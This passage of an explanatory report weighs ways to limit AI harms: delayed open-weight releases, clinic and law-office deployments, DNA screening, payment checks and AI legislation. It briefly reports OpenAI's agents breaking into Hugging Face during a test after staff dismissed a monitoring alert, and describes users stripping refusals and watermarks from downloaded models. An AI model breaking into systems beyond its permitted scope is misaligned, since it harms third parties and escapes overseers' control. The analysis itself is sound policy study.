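Z.ai's two-week delay was long enough to test the model, but by Anthropic's figures, an open-source project needs about two weeks to fix one serious flaw. If Z.ai reported all 2,436 of its discoveries on the day it announced the model, few users could have received the fixes before the weights came out. Three months would have helped those projects more, but Z.ai would have lost customers, and another company might have published a similar model in the meantime.

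Restricting Mythos Preview was probably worthwhile, because it kept one of the best attack tools of the spring away from most attackers while defenders fixed thousands of flaws. But many of the 10,000 flaws discovered were still unfixed when the time ran out, so the benefit was smaller than that total suggests. The attacks on Firefox show that even a developer that used the time well could still be attacked through its newest fixes.

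The same problem returned in November, when anyone could download a model that did about as well in AISI's tests as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted in June. Defenders can expect more head starts of about five months as long as this lag holds, and they would gain more from each one if they made repairs faster.

### Why biology may be different

A delay has two benefits. It postpones attackers' access to the tool, and it gives defenders time to reduce the damage the tool can do. Software defenders get a lot of the second benefit because they can fix flaws quickly. Five months is a long time for Mozilla to fix flaws, but a short time to develop and distribute a vaccine or to pass a law that makes companies check orders for DNA.

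The first benefit could still be large. Suppose a biologically capable open-weight model would add two percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophic attack. A five-month delay would avoid about 0.8 of a percentage point, even if nobody used the time to prepare. For an attack that could kill a million people, that is an expected saving of about 8,000 lives. (The figures are invented, and the saving would be much smaller if attackers already had a similar model.)

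We would also learn very little about biological risk from Lambert's kind of test. Criminals attack computers every day, so a large change in their abilities should show up within months, even if its cause is hard to establish. Biological attacks are extremely rare. If a model raised the yearly chance of one from 1% to 3%, the chance of getting through three months without an attack would fall only from 99.7% to 99.2%. Three months without an attack would therefore be almost no evidence that the model's release was safe.

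The lag may also be different for abilities other than hacking. AISI says its hacking estimates support no conclusions about them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But CAISI didn't check in that test whether the answers were correct, so they may not have been much help.

Biology is in some ways easier to protect against misuse than hacking. An attacker can test an exploit thousands of times on a computer, but laboratory work takes materials, skill and weeks of waiting, so biological attackers may need much longer to benefit from a new model. Developers can also filter dangerous biology out of the training data with little loss to most users, which is much harder to do with hacking. In biology, a developer might therefore reduce the risk more by leaving this knowledge out of an open-weight model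 than by publishing the complete model a few months later.

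## How well careful organisations control the harms of ordinary use

A hospital that uses a model to draft letters faces much the same risks whether Z.ai holds back its weights for two weeks or five months. The main risk is an honest mistake, which everyone involved wants to prevent, so if responsible use can keep risks manageable anywhere, it should do so here.

### Risk assessment step by step

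The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to this work, NIST AI 600-1. It covers risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024). Autio, Schwartz and colleagues describe it in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* as a companion to NIST's voluntary general framework for AI.

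The general framework has four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means deciding who is responsible. For a single tool, the other three parts amount to roughly six steps. The table shows these steps for an imaginary law office and for Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya that uses an AI tool to check clinicians' work.

| Step | Law office | Penda's clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Define the task | Draft court filings for a lawyer to revise | Check notes for mistakes during a visit, leaving every decision to the clinician |
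| List the failures | Invented cases, misread cases, overturned cases, arguments that hurt the client | Bad advice, missed errors, so many alerts that clinicians ignore them |
| Measure them | Run the model on old filings and count the errors | Staff audited 100 uses of an earlier version and found no harmful advice |
| Add checks | Look up every citation and read every cited case | Clinicians have to acknowledge a serious alert before they continue |
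| Monitor | Record every error that a lawyer or a court finds | Managers track how many visits end with a serious alert unresolved |
| Stop if needed | Withdraw the tool if errors pass a limit set beforehand | An independent board could recommend suspending a later trial |

The law office's list of failures comes from *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), which also matches each error with a check. A free online search can catch only one of the four errors, a case that doesn't exist. To find out whether a later court overturned a case, a lawyer generally needs a paid service. Somebody has to read the case to see whether it supports the point, and only a lawyer who knows the client can spot a harmful concession.

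Errors are hard to measure before launch because a small test can miss them. Suppose a law office tests a model on 100 old filings and finds no invented cases. A model that invents a case in 3% of filings would still pass that test about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the office can't rule out a rate of 3%. If it files 1,000 documents a year, about 30 would contain an invented case at that rate. The office therefore has to keep counting errors after launch.

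### Models that guess when they don't know

The choice of model also affects how many errors the office has to catch. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It measures both a model's factual knowledge and its ability to recognise gaps in that knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly.

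Leading models differ enormously on this measure. In its October 2026 post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, the company put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. (The Claude and GPT models ran at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at a high setting.)

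A low rate doesn't make a model useful. In one of Artificial Analysis' rankings, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declines most of the questions it can't answer, of which there are probably many. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, but its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was only 43. It must therefore have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and left only about 9% without a definite answer.

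If the law office's lawyers look up everything in the model's output, the model that can answer more questions correctly will probably save more time, but a model that replies "I don't know" when it lacks the answer is safer for lawyers who tend to trust what they read.

An AI tool that searches legal databases can be more accurate than a model that answers without searching, but it still makes mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialist legal research tools. Those tools have probably improved since, but a law office would need to test the current versions on its own work to know by how much.

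### What EU law asks of deployers

The EU's AI Act will make some of these steps compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Its rules cover areas including risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal*. Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

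These duties don't apply yet, so there is no evidence yet on whether they reduce errors. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They will apply to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, which can include medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

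Even then, many everyday tools will remain outside the high-risk rules. A system that decides which emergency patients to treat first is high-risk, but the hospital's letter-writing assistant probably isn't. The Act's high-risk list also includes AI that helps judges research the law, but not AI that does the same for a private law office.

The Act also requires companies that provide AI systems to mark AI-generated content so that others can detect it. This duty has only just begun, because the amendments postponed it until 2 December 2026, according to the law firm VdA. Separate transparency rules apply to deployers.

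A duty to stop using a risky system works only if somebody recognises the risk in time, and even experts can fail to do so. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff to suspicious activity during a test, but they decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during the test.

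### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns, provide most primary care in Kenya. At Penda's clinics, a tool called AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit. A green tick means it found no problem, a yellow bell marks a moderate concern, and a red pop-up marks a serious one. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert but can disregard the advice.

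*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 of these clinics. Penda randomly chose which clinicians could see the tool's alerts. Doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

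The tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits. That is a fall of 7.2 percentage points, and since it is also a fall of 12.7%, the rate without the tool must have been

0.072 ÷ 0.127 ≈ 57%

With the tool, the doctors who rated the visits still found a treatment error in about 49% of them. Their definition of an error was broad and included problems such as missing advice for the patient, and two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained one. Even so, the result shows that many mistakes can remain in a careful deployment.

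The way Penda introduced the tool seems to have mattered a lot. In the first month, clinicians had some initial training but little further encouragement, and treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could easily have been chance. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software recorded alerts but showed them to no one. So most clinicians either weren't seeing the alerts or weren't acting on them.

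Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the alerts often arrived too late because heavy use had slowed the software. They cut the average response time to under three seconds. They also recruited respected colleagues as coaches and told each clinician how they compared with others. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

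The model was the same throughout, so the improvement came from how people used it, or from chance, since the uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap. Penda made several changes at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much the coaching or the faster software contributed. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which their first notes triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

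OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. A bigger weakness is that the doctors judged notes rather than patients. The tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes and not in the care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* by having a doctor examine the same patients at two clinics in Nigeria. When Penda phoned its patients after eight days, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

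### Better notes, but no clear benefit to patients

A later trial focused on patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and followed them for 14 days. They counted a treatment as failed if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or died.

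Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

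The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from any advice to clinicians. By one estimate, detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths would require more than 100,000 patients. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely but provides little evidence about a small one. The researchers found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

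Clinicians with the tool did write better notes, and expert reviewers were more likely to find their treatment plans appropriate. The reviewers also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and 4% unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinician's decision about how far to follow the advice wasn't justified in 72% of cases.

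The trial offered no special incentives to use the tool, because the researchers wanted to see how it worked under routine conditions. The results resemble the first month of the earlier study, when people often didn't act on good advice. GPT-4o is now very old, and a more capable model might give better advice, but that wouldn't help a patient whose clinician ignored it.

Fourteen days may also be too short to capture some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri credits the tool with alerting her to a child's heart problem she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. If she had sent the child home, the mistake might not have caused a crisis for months, and the visit would have counted as a success in the trial.

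### Invented cases in court filings

Checking whether a court case exists is easy compared with diagnosing a heart problem. In 2023, a judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. Many courts and professional bodies have since issued orders and guidance on using AI and offered training, but Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* points out that lawyers have continued to make the same mistake.

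Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material in legal filings. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He recorded 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to that date. Most of the people involved were representing themselves, but Hicks notes that more than 800 cases involved licensed lawyers.

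The decline is probably real, because it happened while more lawyers were using AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. If he is right, the fall is better evidence of developers' progress than of lawyers following the rules. He also thinks the total is small, which is reasonable given how many documents courts receive.

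However, the database covers only cases in which a court dealt with the problem. Charlotin says that it doesn't track every fake citation, so the count leaves out those that nobody noticed. It may also miss subtler errors. In tests that Hicks describes, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. A lawyer who checks only that the cited cases exist would miss these errors.

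Invented cases persist mainly because people skip the check. Suppose 50 of the law office's 1,000 yearly filings contain an invented case, a search catches 98% of those, and lawyers forget to search for one filing in ten. The number that reaches a court is

50 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 5.9

A perfect search tool would reduce this only to 5, but the ordinary tool would reduce it to about 3.5 if lawyers forgot to search half as often. Rather than improve the tool, the office would gain more by making the search hard to skip, for example with software that blocks a filing until someone has opened each cited case. Penda's red pop-ups follow the same principle, though its clinicians showed that people can acknowledge a warning without acting on it.

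### Tools that nobody approved

An organisation can build checks only into the tools it knows about. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. In a survey for the software company PagerDuty, 66% of 1,250 office professionals at large companies said they had used AI tools at work that they believed their employer didn't permit. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that up to a third of the 6,000 employees in a Lenovo survey used AI without oversight from their IT department.

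These surveys asked different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. PagerDuty and Lenovo sell technology to employers and may benefit if the problem looks serious. But even the lowest figure would mean that many employees work outside any safeguards their employer has set up.

Employees who use unapproved AI tools often have an understandable reason. In a survey described in Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. Three quarters of the people who used unapproved tools admitted to sharing possibly sensitive information with them. Even so, 57% of these employees said their direct managers knew about and supported their use of such tools, and a written ban has little effect when managers help staff to ignore it.

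The obvious danger for the hospital is that a nurse will paste a patient's notes into a personal chatbot account because the approved assistant is slow or can't translate a letter. The notes then leave the hospital's computers, and nobody has tested the chatbot on the hospital's patient records. An approved tool that does the job would probably prevent more of this than another warning would. The hospital could find out what its approved tools lack by asking staff which tools they use, if staff can answer without fear of punishment.

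Careful deployment can reduce errors by an organisation's staff who want to do their jobs well, particularly if someone makes sure they act on the checks. It can't stop outsiders who mean harm, such as someone running their own copy of a model.

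## Measures that work outside the model

A person with his own altered copy of a model still needs services he doesn't control to act on its output, such as a bank to collect money, a supplier to provide DNA or a social network to post pictures. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that nobody can practically stop skilled users from misusing models, so policy has to concentrate on the effects of misuse. Measures aimed at those effects can still work when nobody can see or control the model.

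### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence usually has to buy the DNA in pieces. A supplier that screens orders compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and staff review any match. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a plausible use for the material. A chatbot can explain how to assemble the pieces but can't supply them, so screening works the same way whether the customer used a hosted model, a private copy or a textbook.

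American DNA suppliers began screening orders voluntarily. A newer federal policy covers federally funded science but not other buyers, such as a stranger who pays for his own DNA. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that only Congress can close this gap. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds unusually broad support for a law, including from the industry, but warns of deadlock in Congress and the limits of American jurisdiction. The UK, the EU and New Zealand have their own efforts. If the United States made screening a condition of selling there, foreign suppliers might adopt it to keep their American customers.

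Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines for making it, to screen both orders and customers. They also want 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Since these are targets, present performance is presumably worse.

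Even reaching them would leave a sizeable hole. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, 90% of those catch a particular dangerous order, and an attacker picks a supplier at random. The chance of a refusal is

0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

If a refusal has no other consequence, the attacker can try elsewhere. After three suppliers, the chance that at least one has filled the order is

1 − 0.72³ ≈ 63%

If the first company to refuse an attacker's order reports it and this leads the police to him, his chance of getting the order filled stays at 28%. Reporting suspicious orders may therefore matter as much as persuading the last few companies to screen. An attacker who knows which companies don't screen doesn't need to guess, so Joshua and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to keep bad actors unsure which suppliers are lax.

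Customer checks should work best against people who have no laboratory and no good explanation for their order. They would be much less effective against the scientists in Anthropic's records, who had institutional backing and could describe their work as vaccine research. Some of those scientists were redesigning toxins by computer, and a redesigned sequence may no longer resemble anything in a supplier's database. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall and McQuade, 2026) therefore treats screening as one part of prevention and has separate chapters on detecting an outbreak, tracing its source and responding to it.

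### Stopping payments and finding linked accounts

The pensioner who believes the fake bank email loses nothing until money leaves her account. Her bank can check that the name on the receiving account matches the name she typed, hold an unusual transfer for a few hours, or phone her on a number it already has. The receiving bank can check the identity of anyone who opens an account and freeze one that suddenly collects money from strangers. These measures don't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the email. In the earlier example, a model raised the number of victims from one to three per 1,000 emails. Stopping two thirds of the resulting transfers would bring the number back to one.

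It is hard to tell how well these checks work against AI-assisted fraud, because victims and their banks rarely know whether a model was involved. Coverage varies by country and payment method, and a swindler who persuades a victim to pay in cryptocurrency avoids most of the checks. The checks also delay honest payments, so a bank that bears none of the loss from fraud has little reason to annoy its customers with them. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund fraud victims for many bank transfers, which gives banks a reason to check payments more carefully.

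Social networks can look for accounts that one group secretly runs. The accounts may share devices or payment details, post at the same hours, or promote the same new websites. These patterns are harder to disguise than copied text, which has become a weaker clue because a propagandist can now have a model write every comment differently. But this method does least against the campaigns that seem to reach the most people. The Iranian journalists' articles appeared in real outlets, and the Russian operation in the Central African Republic had a radio station, so there was no cluster of fake accounts for a social network to remove.

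Labels on AI-made material are unreliable when anyone can run the model. Tse and colleagues explain that the provider of a hosted model can add a watermark to everything the model produces, but someone with the weights can run the model without the watermark or remove it by fine-tuning. Rescorla suggests improving ways to prove where legitimate material came from. For example, a broadcaster could digitally sign its recordings, and a forger with a private copy of a model couldn't reproduce the signature. This wouldn't have helped with the fake recording about La Paz's water supply, though, because nobody expects a leaked recording to be signed.

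### The case for adapting, and its limit

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made the general case for such measures in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argued that controlling which AI systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They wanted society to also reduce the expected harm from AI capabilities that have already spread. They divided the measures for doing this into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. In the bank email example, deterring the swindler would be avoidance, stopping the transfer defence, and refunding the pensioner a remedy.

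This argument is convincing for fraud, where all three are possible and a failure costs money. It is less convincing where a remedy can't restore what people lost, as with a death or a sexual image that a child's whole school has seen. Removal laws help with such images only after somebody has posted them.

Adaptation also takes time. If open-weight models stay about five months behind hosted ones, and a new screening law takes 18 months to pass and put into effect, lawmakers have to start 13 months before any hosted model has the dangerous ability, relying on a forecast. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. The dilemma is milder for DNA screening and payment checks than for most AI rules, because both are also useful against people who don't use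 AI. Screening would still make it harder to buy a pathogen even if a government had overestimated the danger from AI.

Faster patching is another form of adaptation, but hospitals and small firms with old equipment are slow to patch. Rescorla thinks AI currently favours attackers in cybersecurity and may for some time.

### What the EU requires of model developers

Rules on release apply before anyone has a copy of the model. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and makes its weights and the main facts about it public, is exempt from the first two duties.

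The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Tse and colleagues, providers of such models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from intruders, even under an open licence. These duties suit a hosted model better than one with published weights, because a provider can't report incidents it never hears about, and protecting the weights from theft achieves little once they are public.

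A small open image model would probably fall well below the threshold, even though such models have caused some of the best-documented harm. People who alter a model legally become its provider if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a company that strips the safeguards from a leading model and sells the result may take on the duties. Someone who does the same at home isn't putting anything on the market, and is unlikely to comply anyway.

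### American bills and voluntary commitments

The United States had no comparable federal law in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen, 2026) reports that it relies on the Commerce Department and independent auditors. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi criticized an earlier version for permanently overriding state laws without requiring companies to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level. The revised bill no longer overrides state laws permanently, but Transformer reports that it still contains no binding federal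 safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's stricter MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is more than three times the five-month lag of open-weight models.

Of these powers, only approval before release could stop people from getting private copies of a dangerous model. It would have to cover published weights as well as paid services, and it would work only on developers that American law can reach. Moonshot and Z.ai, which made the leading open-weight models of 2026, are Chinese. An American regulator might be able to keep their models off American hosting sites, but people could still download them elsewhere.

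Other bills would let someone switch a model off. Kristoffersen describes one that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security slow or halt advanced models, and another that would give private actors a similar power. Such a switch could have stopped OpenAI's agents. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, however, the switch works only if they leave it in.

The commitments already in force are voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These steps implement the White House accord that companies signed in September. An auditor might notice a warning that staff have explained away, as OpenAI's staff did in June. But the six don't include Reflection AI, Moonshot, Z.ai or Hugging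 Face, so the accord leaves out much of the supply of open-weight models. A June executive order also directed agencies to adopt a voluntary review of models before release. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that the government's testing agreements with developers cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It adds that nobody seems to be planning systematic tests of how models answer other requests for help with terrorism.

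### Chinese models and China's own controls

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) says that the chairs want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to strengthen American open models. The chairs' report is not binding. Its recommendations address a real problem for deployers such as power companies, which might come to depend on a model they can't trust. They would not stop criminals who choose a Chinese model because it works, and stronger American open models would give those criminals another option.

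China could do more about the supply of open-weight models. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would apply to Chinese exporters, including companies that install restricted models abroad, but not to foreigners' access through websites, apps and APIs. It also exempts technology already released as open source, so models such as GLM-5.3 would stay available. Future open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. If officials used that process to ask for the kind of worst-case testing that OpenAI did on gpt-oss, it could affect the world's supply more than any of the American bills. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but the controls could also become a formality.

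The same problem affects every rule on release. Tse and colleagues' condition that a model be safe even in an uncensored version is strict, but if one country enforced it alone, the main effect would be that people download other countries' models instead. One country's rule can still be worthwhile if that country's developers are well ahead of the others, because it delays the date when anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

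### What hosting sites could be made to do

Hosting sites are easier to find than their users. A law could require these sites to verify the identity of people who upload or download the most capable models, remove copies that their makers advertise for crime, and pass developers' warnings on to everyone who downloaded a copy. Tse and colleagues describe official Chinese guidance that already asks developers and open-source communities to agree on common rules, tell users about the risks, and state which uses they prohibit.

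Tse and colleagues cite research showing that when people alter a model and upload it again, the new version often lacks the original's restrictions on use. The hosting site could copy the restrictions over automatically, but someone willing to break the law would ignore them too.

Fast takedowns matter more for popular files. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b about 100,000 times a day. If an altered model were downloaded at even a hundredth of that rate, a takedown after one week would come after about 7,000 downloads. Duties on hosting sites would make altered models harder for casual offenders to find, but they would not stop someone who already has the file.

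### Who pays when a private copy does harm

If the law made someone pay for the harm a model does, that person would have a reason to prevent it. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that expert panels on AI and cybersecurity repeatedly identified misaligned incentives and liability as gaps in governance. Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model after release to cause harm.

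The user is the obvious person to hold responsible, and criminal law already does so. But a swindler abroad may never face a court, and he will probably have spent the money. A pensioner he has defrauded might therefore prefer to sue the developer, which has assets and is easier to find.

She would have to show that the model made the difference. Many civil courts ask whether something is more likely than not. In the earlier example, two of every three victims would have kept their money if the model hadn't existed. That is a 67% chance for any one of them, enough to win. But she must also prove that the swindler used this model. If he ran a private copy, she has no provider's records to ask for. Suppose the investigators are 60% sure of the model from traces in his software. The chance that it caused her loss is then

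0.60 × 0.67 ≈ 40%

The victim loses her case, as does every other victim in her position, even though the model may well have caused 40% of their losses. With a hosted model, a court could order the provider to produce its logs, which would at least show which model the perpetrator used. Ordinary liability may therefore burden a provider that keeps records more than a developer that publishes weights and never learns how they are used.

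A legislature could charge developers a levy in proportion to the risk of what they release, and use the money to compensate victims or improve defences. This would avoid the need to trace a particular email to its source. However, someone would have to estimate the risk, and a foreign developer that gives its model weights away has no sales in the country to tax.

Liability is much more promising for accidents than for deliberate misuse. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer. This resembles what Kapoor and Narayanan proposed after the Hugging Face break-in, where the company, its agents and the damage were all known. The draft wouldn't cover a model that does exactly what a malicious user intended. It would seem harsh to blame a hosting site for one file among hundreds of thousands, but fair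 to hold it responsible for leaving up a model that it knew the developer was advertising for cyberattacks.

### Predictions to check later

The Belfer Center's pre-mortem ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major terrorist attack with AI help. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote it, discussed such an attack in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* He defined it as one that kills or seriously hurts over 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. He said companies and government institutes worry most about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and predicted that the attacker would probably use either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one.

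An attack that used a well-safeguarded hosted model, or weights stolen from a careful developer, would count against this prediction. But after an attack, people will be tempted to call any safeguard that failed a poor one. It would be fairer to set the standard for good safeguards now, for instance by how many hours outside experts needed to get past them before release.

The prediction also covers two outcomes that would support different policies. If the attacker used a poorly safeguarded hosted model, stricter duties for providers might have prevented the attack, but a ban on publishing weights would not have. If he used an open-weight model, the case for limits on release would be stronger, unless he could have managed with a hosted model or a textbook. Investigators would have to find his computer to know which he used. They should also establish whether he got what he needed through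 a DNA supplier, a bank or an unpatched server, because that would be a reason to improve that defence whichever model he used.

### How the measures compare

The table rates each measure separately against misuse of hosted models, misuse of open-weight models, and accidents in honest use. Unless noted otherwise, the open-weight column assumes the attacker already has a private copy of the model and has removed its refusals.

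| Measure | Misuse of hosted models | Misuse of open-weight models | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring | Useful, but depends on the provider's effort | Fails | Some help, as when a model declines to give dangerous advice |
| Filtering dangerous material from training data | Useful in biology | Lasts longer than refusals, until someone retrains the model or supplies the information | Little effect |
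| Staged release and vetted access | Strong while the provider keeps the weights | Only delays the first private copy | Gives time to find faults |
| Screening DNA orders | Works where suppliers screen | Works equally well | Little effect |
| Payment and identity checks | Work against many frauds | Work equally well | Catch some mistaken payments |
| Detecting linked accounts | Works against networks of fake accounts | Works equally well | Little effect |
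| Faster patching | Works once users install the fix | Works equally well | Also limits what a runaway agent can break into |
| Removing sexual images | Helps after publication | Helps after publication, but not with images kept private | Little effect |
| Approval and audits before release | Can force better safeguards | Can prevent the first copy, but only from developers within the law's reach | Can reveal faults early |
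| Duties for hosting sites | Little effect | Make altered copies harder to find, but don't affect those already downloaded | Can spread warnings and corrections |
| Liability | Provider's records can supply proof | Often fails for lack of proof | Strong, because the responsible company is usually known |
| Deployers' own checks | Little effect on outsiders | Little effect on outsiders | Strong if staff act on them |
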